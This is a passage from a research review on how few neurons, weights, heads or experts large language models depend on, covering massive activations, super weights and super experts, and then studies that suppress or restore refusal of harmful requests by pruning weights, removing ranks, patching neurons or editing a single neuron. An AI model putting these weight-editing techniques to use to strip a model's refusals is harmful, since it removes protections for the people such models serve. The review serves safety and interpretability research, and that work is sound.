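Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, intervened one step earlier. They picked out the neurons with the largest activations at the start-of-text token, in the feed-forward block where massive activations arise, and set all the weights that feed into these neurons to zero. They called these "massive weights" because of the activations they produce, although the individual weights needn't be large. A neuron with no input has an activation of zero, so this is equivalent to ablating the neurons. In Llama-3-8B, five neurons have 40,960 such weights, or 0.0005 per cent of the model.

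The researchers also kept these five neurons and ablated all the others in the same block. The table gives average perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five tests.

| Model | Unchanged | Without the five neurons | With only the five neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2 / 73% | 123 / 39% | 21 / 71% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4 / 80% | 7,707 / 39% | 6.9 / 59% |
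| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.6 / 81% | 1,135 / 38% | 5.8 / 76% |

Oh and colleagues concluded that pre-training concentrates on the massive weights. A simpler explanation for the last column is that a large model can mostly do without any one early feed-forward block, as long as something still produces the massive activation. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single neuron in the block was nearly enough.

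Models can also learn to depend less on these neurons. After ordinary fine-tuning with a method called DoRA, ablating three of them cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 76 to 40 per cent. When Oh and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning while randomly switching the massive weights off, often at first and less often later, accuracy after the same ablation was 73 per cent. The same procedure with a different fine-tuning method gave only 48 per cent, so the protection isn't reliable. But its success with DoRA, after fewer than 600 training steps, suggests that the rest of the network can do most of what the model needs without these neurons.

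### A normalisation weight in LLaMA2-13B

An earlier example involves a different kind of weight, the learned gain that a normalisation layer applies to each coordinate. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed one of these gains in LLaMA2-13B, which has 5,120 coordinates.

| Gain changed | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.87 |
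| Coordinate 2100, second layer, multiplied by 4 | 258 |
| Coordinate 2100, second layer, multiplied by 10 | 4,363 |
| Coordinate 2100, second layer, reset to 1 | 83,224 |
| Coordinate 2100, first layer, multiplied by 10 or reset to 1 | 5.87 |
| Coordinate 2800 or 4200, second layer, multiplied by 10 or reset to 1 | 5.86 |

Even the fourfold increase made the model continue "Fudan University is located in" with strings such as "tet tet". Resetting the gain to 1, its value before training, did more damage than multiplying it by 10, so the trained gain is probably below 0.1, and all three changes gave the attention block a much larger value in that coordinate than it normally receives.

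This model has massive activations in two coordinates, 2100 and the one the super weight writes to. The findings may therefore share a cause, but the link isn't direct. Massive activations normally first appear in the layer that contains the super weight, which is the fourth layer in this model. The gain is in the second layer, so changing it can't simply magnify a massive activation that already exists there. It might prevent the massive activation from forming, or make it form at the wrong tokens. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure massive activations, which researchers had not yet described. Recording them after changing the gain would show whether one of these effects breaks the model.

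### Three units do little, the fourth breaks the model

Models can collapse abruptly. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Qin, Yu and colleagues looked for small critical sets of internal units in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked the units by how much their activations changed. They then set the units to zero one by one, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

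Fifteen of the models needed 3 to 10 units, the range that Qin and colleagues give on their conference slides. The other six needed 11 to 45. These figures are upper limits, because a set that includes a critical unit ranked 45th also includes the 44 units ranked above it, whether or not they matter. The severity also varied, with perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B but only from 7 to 101 in Qwen2.5-32B.

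In Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers tested every combination of the four critical units.

| Units set to zero | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

The threshold also appears in the model's average loss. Removing three units raised the loss by at most 0.33, while removing all four raised it by 11.4. The jump in perplexity is therefore not just a result of perplexity growing exponentially with loss. Ablating these units one at a time would have made each look unimportant.

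Qin and colleagues suggest that the units form a tightly connected circuit in which the others can compensate for a missing member. A more specific possible explanation is normalisation. The spike token from LLaMA2-7B in the last section has two large entries, 2,557 and −1,507, and the rest are about 0.2. Normalisation shrinks these small entries to about 0.004. Removing the larger of the two big entries only doubles that to 0.008, but removing both raises it to about 1, more than 200 times the original value, so later layers receive a completely different vector. In the talk *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu similarly proposes that outliers rescale all the other values through the normalisation layers. Nobody has tested whether this causes the threshold in Llama-3.2-1B.

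The explanation works only if the critical units produce or carry massive activations. Qin and colleagues argue that these units aren't outliers, because the results were the same at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision. The matching results rule out rounding errors, but an activation can be enormous at any precision. Most of the critical units are in the down-projections, where super weights are also found. The units are probably not neurons in the sense used here, since the study counts over 1.1 billion "neurons" in a 72-billion-parameter model, and a model of that size would have only a few million feed-forward neurons. They may be entries of a block's output. If so, zeroing them would remove massive activations directly.

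The researchers also consider their result more severe than the loss of a super weight, because three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks. That comparison depends on how the tests are scored. On one of their multiple-choice tests, an answer counted only if the model wrote it in a set phrase, which a model producing gibberish can't do. Most tests in the super weight study compare the probabilities of fixed options, so the same model would score about as well as guessing.

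### Super experts

Many large models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) found that a few "super experts" create the massive activations. Mixtral has one among its 256 experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among 6,144, and DeepSeek-R1 has ten among more than 15,000. In Qwen3, the router gives these experts exceptionally high scores at the first token. When the researchers made the model skip them, the massive activations disappeared and the attention sink lost around 90 per cent of its attention.

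| Model and tests | Unchanged | Super experts removed | Same number of random experts removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral, nine standard tests | 67.8% | 49.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, nine standard tests | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, five reasoning and coding tests | 69.4% | 4.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, five reasoning and coding tests | 75.6% | 1.8% | 75.5% |

Su, Li and colleagues conclude that the models lose their ability to reason. If so, the super experts might control one kind of behaviour, especially as DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2. But an accumulation of small errors could also explain the failures, because reasoning models write very long answers. If a damaged model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going irreversibly wrong at each token, it has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding this in a 10-token answer and less than a 1 per cent chance in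 a 5,000-token answer. The damaged models did tend to repeat themselves until they reached the maximum length. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the damaged models on short reasoning problems and on long texts that need little reasoning.

### Which models are exposed?

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag concluded that removing super weights doesn't harm every model, but their experiments give only weak support for this. In five models they zeroed super weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five collapsed, with perplexities above 3,500. In five other models they zeroed the two largest weights, which had no effect, but those may not have been super weights. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for a layer where both an input and an output of the down-projection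 are extremely large, and they had already shown that removing large weights is mostly harmless.

Other studies suggest that at least three of the five unaffected models have critical components. Qin and colleagues broke the same version of Qwen2.5-1.5B by zeroing 11 units, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 3B by zeroing four. But Gemma 2 9B is probably robust. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing its massive activations did little harm, and Oh and colleagues switched off the entire feed-forward block in Gemma 2 models without a noticeable loss of accuracy. These models normalise each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may prevent them from depending on any one block.

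Some evidence suggests that mixtures of experts depend less on single weights. Wesel (2025) tested four of them in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post from the company Ceramic. Only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text after Wesel zeroed the weights that looked like super weights. In Qwen3, these weights were in the three super experts that Su, Li and colleagues had identified. Wesel suggests that the other models' training spreads work more evenly across experts, but didn't test this. Some extreme activations remained in those models after the suspected weights were zeroed, so the search may have missed their source. And removing all the super experts considerably damaged both Mixtral, which has one, and DeepSeek-R1, which has ten.

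Models that process images differ even more from one another. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that when neurons were masked step by step, LLaVA collapsed at step 5 and InstructBLIP at step 1,200. A model's design seems to matter more than its age, since Gemma 2 came out before Qwen3.

### A point of failure

If a component controls a behaviour, adjusting it should change that behaviour and leave most others unchanged. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3. Moderate increases improved average accuracy very slightly and decreases lowered it, but Yu and colleagues didn't report any particular behaviour that became stronger or weaker.

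Training these weights doesn't work well either. Subramanian and colleagues froze all the other weights in OLMo-1B and trained between 100 and 8,192 of what they called super weights on a multiple-choice science test. Accuracy fell from 61 per cent to about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices, accuracy rose to 64 per cent, though they ran this comparison only once. They describe how they chose the super weights in two conflicting ways, but OLMo-1B has only two super weights by the original definition, so nearly all the weights they trained must not have met it. The experiment still gives a reason not to assume that the weights a model most depends on are the best ones to adjust.

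The damage is also too general to show that the altered weights control a particular behaviour. Zhao and colleagues identified the 3 per cent of LLaMA2-7B's weights that changed least when they fine-tuned it on six languages. Altering these weights raised perplexity above 25,000 in all 30 languages they tested, while altering a random 3 per cent did far less harm. They interpreted the weights as a region for linguistic competence. But the sensitive weights cluster in the rows and columns of a few coordinates, and breaking something that every computation relies on would also ruin the model's performance in all 30 languages.

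None of these studies measured refusal or tone. To show that a few components control refusal in particular, an experiment has to stop the model from refusing while leaving it able to write fluent, sensible answers, because gibberish can be mistaken for a loss of refusal.

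## How many neurons, heads or weights does refusal depend on?

Removing a very small part of a chat model can stop it from refusing harmful requests while leaving it able to write sensible answers. Estimates of that part's size range from a single neuron to about 3 per cent of the weights. A study that restored safe behaviour, rather than removing it, needed up to 6 per cent of the neurons. But the parts a study finds depend on its method and prompts, and many of them also help the model follow ordinary instructions. Although there is good evidence that disabling a few components can stop a model from refusing, the evidence that refusal is stored in one small place is much weaker.

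### Separating refusal from general ability

To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is harmful and write a suitable reply. It also needs most of these abilities to answer harmless requests. A search for the weights that matter most during refusals will therefore find many that the model also needs for other tasks.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed the weights in Llama2-7B-chat that scored highest for importance to refusals. The model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six language tests fell from 58 to about 35 per cent, below the 38 per cent or so expected from guessing. The study counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase, even gibberish, as a successful attack.

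They then scored the weights a second time, on ordinary instructions, and selected only those that were important for refusals but not for the ordinary tasks. Removing this set, less than 3 per cent of the weights, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90 per cent, while accuracy stayed above 50 per cent. When the harmful requests were also modified adversarially, removing less than 1 per cent was enough. Removing a random 10 per cent of the weights brought accuracy below 50 per cent.

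A fall in accuracy from 58 to 50 per cent would remove about 40 per cent of the model's lead over guessing, so some of the models that pass this threshold could be noticeably damaged, although Wei and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as mild. Their second method, which removes ranks instead of weights, gives a clearer example. In one case, accuracy stayed at 58 per cent while the model failed to refuse 71 per cent of harmful requests in normal use.

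A rank is one piece of a weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be written as a sum of up to 4,096 pieces, each of which writes its output along a single direction. Removing fewer than 100 of these pieces, or about 2.5 per cent, was enough to suppress refusal. This change is sparse in directions but not in weights, because removing a single rank can change every weight in the matrix. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix of ones has one rank, and removing it changes all four weights.

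The 3 per cent figure refers to individual weights, although the study calls them neurons. In a model of this size, that is about 200 million weights.

### Freezing the important weights

If refusal depends on certain weights, freezing them might protect it during further training. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data is harmless, so Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama2-7B-chat on ordinary, harmless instructions. They froze the weights that scored highest for refusals and trained the rest. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

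| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped only when there was very little training. After training on 100 examples, the model lost nearly all its refusals even when two-thirds of its weights, including all the highest-scoring ones, were frozen.

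Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Alternatively, the mechanism may still work but no longer receive the inputs that used to trigger it, because earlier weights have changed. In either case, leaving the important weights intact isn't enough to preserve refusal.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that two studies from 2025 did preserve refusal by freezing the parts they had identified. Those studies froze whole layers or rows and columns of weight matrices, whereas Wei and colleagues froze single weights.

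### Neurons that restore safe behaviour

When removing components stops a model from refusing, the cause may be general damage to the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* by adding safe behaviour to models that lacked it. They trained three models with about 7 billion parameters (Llama2, Mistral and Gemma) to follow instructions, then trained a second version of each to prefer harmless answers.

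To find the neurons that safety training had affected, the researchers ran both versions of the model on the same text, a prompt followed by one version's answer. They recorded each feed-forward neuron's activation at every token of the answer and ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions. They call this method generation-time activation contrasting. It covers the whole answer because harmful content may appear only after many tokens.

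The researchers tested the top-ranked neurons with a method they call dynamic activation patching. Ordinary patching copies activations once and looks at the next token. Dynamic patching repeats the copying for each new token until the answer is complete. At each step, both models processed the text so far, and the researchers copied the chosen neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the model without safety training. That model then produced one token, which they added to the text.

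The answers became gradually safer as the researchers patched more neurons. They report that patching 20,000 neurons recovered over 90 per cent of the safety-trained model's performance. Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, didn't improve safety.

The 90 per cent figure appears to be a ratio of raw scores from a model that rates how harmful an answer is. These scores can be positive or negative, so the ratio depends on where zero falls on the scale. A more meaningful measure is the share of the improvement from safety training that the patched neurons reproduced, which we can calculate from the published scores.

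| Set of harmful prompts | Llama2 | Mistral | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| RedTeam | 104% | 87% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| JailBreakLLMs | 80% | 74% | 77% |

The average is 84 per cent, which is still a large effect. The effect also appeared on prompts that the researchers hadn't used to find the neurons. Patching barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text.

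The 20,000 neurons could be transmitting a refusal signal that other parts of the network compute. The safety-trained model processes the whole text before the researchers copy anything, so activations in its later layers may already reflect that signal. The random control shows that not every group of neurons can transmit the signal, but it doesn't show that the selected neurons compute it.

The training method also limited what the study could find, because it only rescaled the activations of feed-forward neurons and didn't change the attention blocks. Developers of chat models usually train far more of the network, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know how training more of it would affect the safety neurons.

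### The same neurons serve helpfulness

Chen and colleagues then trained other versions of the models to give more helpful answers and used the same method to find the neurons involved. About 15,000 neurons appeared in both the safety and the helpfulness sets. If each set contained 20,000 neurons, as in the main experiment, two sets chosen at random from Llama2 would share only about 1,100.

Some of the overlap could arise because neurons with large activations change most in any kind of training. This can't explain all of it, because the rankings for reasoning and for extracting information from text were much less similar to the safety ranking.

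The researchers next copied the activations of the shared neurons between safety-trained and helpfulness-trained models. Safety-trained models that received activations from helpfulness-trained ones gave more helpful and less safe answers. In Llama2, for example, the helpfulness score rose by 9.3 points and the harmfulness score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction made answers safer and less helpful.

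Safe and helpful behaviour therefore differ in the pattern of these neurons' activations, which a list of safety neurons doesn't include. The neurons' effects on the output are also not obviously related to safety. For example, some of the top safety neurons in Llama2 promote food-related words, conjunctions or closing brackets.

### Claims of under 1 per cent

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a lower estimate in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. They use "neuron" for a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention blocks. They call a neuron a safety neuron if removing it noticeably changes the model's internal processing of every harmful prompt in a collection.

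The table shows the effect of removing about 0.5 per cent of the neurons. Each cell gives the average attack success rate on three sets of harmful prompts, followed by the average accuracy on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

| Model | Unchanged | Random neurons removed | Safety neurons removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 4% / 37% | 6% / 36% | 87% / 35% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 19% / 71% | 22% / 68% | 83% / 68% |
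| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37% / 51% | 39% / 52% | 87% / 50% |

The small loss of accuracy is good evidence that the models still worked. It is also surprising, because Zhao and colleagues used only harmful prompts to define their safety neurons, and a neuron that the model needs for all text should meet the same definition. Wei and colleagues found that removing the parts most important for refusals ruined the model unless they left in place the parts needed for other tasks. Zhao and colleagues did find some overlap with neurons used for general processing, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell why the overlap did so little damage here.

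The share is also small partly because the definition counts a neuron only if it matters for every prompt. Adding prompts can therefore shorten the list of neurons but never lengthen it. If two prompts each depend on 5 per cent of the neurons and have half of those in common, either prompt alone would give an estimate of 5 per cent, and the two together would give 2.5 per cent.

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same method to ten models and trained only the selected neurons. These neurons contained between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent of the weights in nine of the models, but almost 16 per cent in Phi-4-mini.

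Zhao and colleagues reported that training them cut the average attack success rate in Llama3-8B-Instruct from 65.5 to 2 per cent. But in tests by Behrouzi and colleagues, which used prompts written to get around refusal, the average was 50 per cent after this training and 45 per cent without it. This casts doubt on how well the training method generalises, but not on the removal results.

Behrouzi and colleagues had more success with their own method. They selected feed-forward neurons whose activations predicted whether a prompt was harmful, and trained changes to those neurons while freezing the rest of the model. The attack success rate fell to 1.1 per cent. Most of this gain probably didn't depend on selecting the right neurons, because a general method that makes small changes throughout the feed-forward blocks reduced the rate to 7.6 per cent with the same training data.

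### Attention heads

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) measured how much removing each attention head affected a model's response to harmful prompts. Most heads had little effect, but a few had a large one. Li and colleagues cite a finding from this line of work that removing one head made harmful answers 16 times as common.

This ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A rate can rise 16-fold only if it starts at about 6 per cent or less, and if it rose from 1 to 16 per cent, the model would still refuse most requests.

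Attention heads that recognise harm also may not control refusal. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads in Llama2-7B-chat to tell harmful from harmless instructions, and more than half of the probes were over 95 per cent accurate. But removing the heads with the best probes suppressed refusal less than removing the selected weights did, when both reduced the model's accuracy by the same amount.

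Researchers also disagree about which kind of block matters more. Zhao and colleagues found 77 per cent of Llama2-7B-chat's safety neurons in attention blocks. Wei and colleagues found that safety and general ability were easier to separate in feed-forward blocks, and Siu and colleagues' steering experiments used mostly feed-forward sublayers.

### From one neuron to several per cent

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. It reports that single neurons can control whether a model refuses, in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The table compares the other main estimates.

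| Study | Unit | Share | Test | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | single weights | under 3% | removal suppresses refusal | Llama2-chat, 7B and 13B |
| Wei and colleagues | ranks of weight matrices | about 2.5% | removal suppresses refusal | Llama2-chat, 7B and 13B |
| Chen and colleagues | feed-forward neurons | 2.9 to 5.7% | patching restores most of the gain from safety training | Llama2, Mistral and Gemma, 7B |
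| Zhao and colleagues | rows and columns of weight matrices | about 0.5% | removal suppresses refusal | Llama2, Llama3 and Mistral, 7B and 8B |
| *On the Role of Attention Heads* | attention heads | a few heads | removal makes harmful answers more common | Llama2-chat and Vicuna, 7B |

Some of the differences disappear when we convert everything to weights. Each feed-forward neuron in Llama2-7B has about 12,000 weights (4,096 in each of three matrices), so 20,000 neurons have about 250 million, or 3.6 per cent of the model. This is close to the 200 million weights that Wei and colleagues removed, although one study reports almost 6 per cent of neurons and the other under 3 per cent of weights. The share found by Zhao and colleagues corresponds to roughly 30 million weights, and one attention head has about 2 million.

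The percentages reported by Chen and colleagues vary only because the models have different numbers of neurons. They patched 20,000 neurons in every model, which is 5.7 per cent of the neurons in Llama2 but 2.9 per cent in Gemma, which has about twice as many. Behrouzi and colleagues trained an average of 0.4 million numbers in models that average 7.6 billion weights, or 0.005 per cent. More weights than that changed, because groups of neurons shared the same trained change.

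Removing refusal and restoring it can also require very different numbers of components. If a model refuses only when 100 components all work, removing any one of them stops the refusal, but a model that lacks all 100 needs every one of them back to refuse again. If the components are backups for each other, so that any one is enough, all 100 must be removed to stop the refusal, and restoring one brings it back.

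Published estimates suggest that refusal depends more on components that all have to work than on components that back each other up, since breaking refusal seems to take fewer components than restoring safe behaviour. This comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different models and units. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure both numbers in the same model and units. A single neuron that can stop refusal would fit this pattern, even if it couldn't produce refusals by itself.

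The number of neurons also depends on how large an effect is required. As Zhao and colleagues removed more safety neurons, harmful answers rose suddenly after 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of all neurons were gone, and refusal had broken down by 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, safety improved gradually with the number of neurons, so a lower target would have given a smaller set.

Most of these estimates come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. In larger models, refusal could depend on the same number of neurons but a smaller share of the total. The share could rise if developers trained newer models more thoroughly to refuse. These studies don't show which effect is stronger.

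### Do different prompts identify the same parts?

If a model has a distinct set of safety components, researchers should find the same set with different collections of harmful prompts. Li and colleagues tested this with four published methods. For most methods, they used ten collections and measured overlap as the number of components found with all ten divided by the number found with at least one. They then removed the components they had found with the same method to be important for ordinary tasks, and measured the overlap again.

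| Method | Overlap | Overlap without components for ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single weights, scored by effect on the model's loss | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Single weights, scored by effect on a layer's output | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| Rows and columns of weight matrices | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Weights added during safety training | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.001 to 0.09 |

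The first two methods come from Wei and colleagues and the third from Zhao and colleagues. The fourth applies to small matrices that researchers add to a model and train for safety. Li and colleagues also tried a method that identifies whole layers, but couldn't reproduce its main result.

They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. But an overlap across ten sets is a strict measure. Suppose each set contains 100 weights, of which 80 appear in all ten sets and 20 appear in no other. The overlap is 80 / (80 + 200), or 0.29, even though any two sets share 80 per cent of their weights. Sets with only about 31 weights common to all ten could have the same overlap, if most of the other weights appeared in nine. An overlap of 0.29 is therefore compatible with a fairly large stable core. It is also far above chance, because if ten random sets each contained 5 per cent of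 the weights, almost no weights would appear in all ten.

The drop in the last column is stronger evidence against a distinct safety region. In the example, suppose 40 of the 80 common weights are also important for ordinary tasks. Removing them leaves 40 common weights and 200 others, and the overlap falls to 0.17. Such a drop suggests that many of the weights shared between prompt sets serve general purposes, and that the weights specific to safety vary more from set to set.

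The scoring method can also produce a high overlap. The score in the second row multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input. The weight's size doesn't depend on the prompts, so large weights will tend to rank highly for any collection of prompts. This would help explain why the overlap is so high at first, and why it falls by about half after the researchers remove the weights that matter for ordinary tasks.

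The results also depend on how similar the prompts are. Nine of the ten prompt collections came from one source and the tenth from another. In one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the last of the nine reduced the overlap by only 3 per cent, but adding the tenth collection at the end reduced it by 24 per cent. When each collection covered a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, the methods based on single weights found more similar sets of weights for harms with similar meanings.

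Li and colleagues compared which components the methods selected, but did not test whether the different sets had the same effect on refusal. The sets might, since more than one small set may be sufficient. Chen and colleagues repeated their training with five random seeds and found over 95 per cent of the same neurons each time. This shows only that their method is repeatable with the same data, whereas Li and colleagues varied the data.

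### Safety neurons in different languages

Comparing languages is another way to test stability. Zhao and colleagues identified safety neurons separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. The overlap between two languages was typically below 30 per cent, and they concluded that each language has its own safety neurons. Yet if each set contains about 0.5 per cent of the neurons, two unrelated sets would overlap by only about 0.5 per cent, so even a 10 per cent overlap would be 20 times the amount expected by chance.

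Later studies found that neurons shared across languages affect safety. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, identified safety neurons using English prompts and amplified them. This reduced harmful answers in several other languages too, though by varying amounts. The overlap in safety neurons was greatest between languages with a lot of training data. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that suppressing the neurons these languages share with languages that have less data made models less safe in many of the latter at once, and that strengthening them made safety more consistent. Models therefore seem to use both shared and language-specific components.

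### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Safety might have its own set of directions even if no particular neurons or weights are specific to it. The set of all vectors that can be built from a chosen group of directions is called a subspace. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a distinct safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*).

They compared each model's weights before and after safety training and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. This improved mathematics more than keeping changes along random directions did, and it also made the harmful training more effective. Directions specific to safety should have mattered more for harmful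 training than for mathematics, so the result suggests that these directions are not specific to safety.

The researchers also mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the change that lay along the supposed safety directions. This made the model less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, with a smaller loss of mathematical ability.

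This is strong evidence that the directions most affected by safety training are general-purpose. Wei and colleagues had similarly ruined their model when they removed the highest-scoring ranks. They could suppress refusal without ruining the model only after excluding the directions that mattered for ordinary tasks. But Ponkshe and colleagues used the main directions of the safety training without excluding those, so their experiment doesn't rule out a smaller safety-specific part.

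Their final test compared activations on harmful prompts with activations on mathematics problems. For two subspaces with k and m dimensions, and with matrices A and B whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span them, the overlap is

overlap = ‖AᵀB‖² / min(k, m)

where ‖AᵀB‖² is the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems, and the researchers took this as evidence against a distinct safety subspace.

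However, this measure could easily miss a single refusal direction. Suppose activations on mathematics problems use 100 directions, and activations on harmful prompts use the same 100 plus a refusal direction. The sum of squares is 100 and the smaller subspace has 100 dimensions, so the overlap is exactly 1. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that removing one direction largely stops a model from refusing.

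## Do other behaviours depend on equally few components?

Researchers have found small sets of neurons or directions that control other behaviours as well as refusal, such as the form of a verb and the language of an answer. The evidence is weaker for hallucination and long reasoning. But many attitudes and personality traits have no consistent direction, and steering them often moves individual answers the wrong way. Researchers have ruled out some explanations for this difference but haven't established the cause.

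### Neurons that make verbs agree

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many feed-forward neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They scored how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form over the wrong one. They then ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to this score, kept the highest-ranked ones as the "circuit" and set all the others to their average activations.

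They judged each circuit by two measures. Let "all" be the score of the intact model and "none" the score with every neuron at its average:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit active − none) / (all − none)

completeness = (score with only the circuit ablated − none) / (all − none)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means its components are sufficient and necessary as a group. Suppose the intact model scores 5 and the fully ablated model scores 1. A circuit that scores 4.8 by itself, and whose removal lowers the model's score to 1.2, has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.05.

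About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. That is 0.04 per cent of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons, a smaller share than most estimates for refusal. The number of different neurons may be lower, because the study counts a neuron separately at each token.

However, the test ablates only feed-forward neurons, so the attention blocks can still carry information from the subject to the verb. The connections between neurons are also less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 per cent faithfulness.

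Many researchers had expected neurons to be a poor unit for this kind of work, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature corresponds to one direction in the activation space.

In this study, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of features. Earlier comparisons favoured features partly because they counted the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output instead of its neurons. A circuit of output coordinates needs about 100 times as many units as a circuit of neurons, both in Llama and in two Gemma 2 models. We'd expect circuits of neurons to be smaller, since the block's design makes neurons, but not output coordinates, a privileged basis.

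A better ranking method closed the rest of the gap. It freezes the non-linear parts of the model at their current values and multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the score. A correction is needed because each neuron multiplies two functions of its input x. With the non-linear factor c frozen, its activation is

n = c (g · x)(u · x)

where g and u are its two sets of input weights. Multiplying the gradient of n by x gives 2n, which counts the neuron twice, so the method halves the result.

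The researchers also traced the answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed relevant, in six groups that included "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of these groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model gave the capital of another state.

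Rescaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of 50 such questions. Like the single-neuron results for refusal, this shows that one neuron can redirect a computation, but not that it performs the whole computation, which here also requires identifying the state Dallas is in.

Arora and colleagues manually excluded 12 neurons from these circuits because they were active in every task. The model may well need them, but they can't explain why it answers "Austin".

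### Switching the language of an answer

A model's output language is among the easiest behaviours to control with few features. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer of two Gemma 2 models. They ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the models and looked for the features whose average activation differed most between languages. Changing one of these features at a single layer switched the output language in up to 90 per cent of cases.

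Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, used a stricter filter. They kept features active in each of 100 sentences in a language, then discarded those also active in each of 100 sequences of random tokens. Fewer than five features per language usually remained in the layer of Llama 3.1 8B that they examined. Projecting out the top two made the model worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected other languages. Steering with a single feature worked nearly as well as steering with several.

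*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found similarly selective damage. In some layers, removing two French features together harmed French more than the combined harm from removing each one separately. This would happen if each feature partly compensates when the other is removed. The features respond to context as well as to single words. For example, a Spanish feature becomes more active on a French or Korean noun when the noun follows Spanish text.

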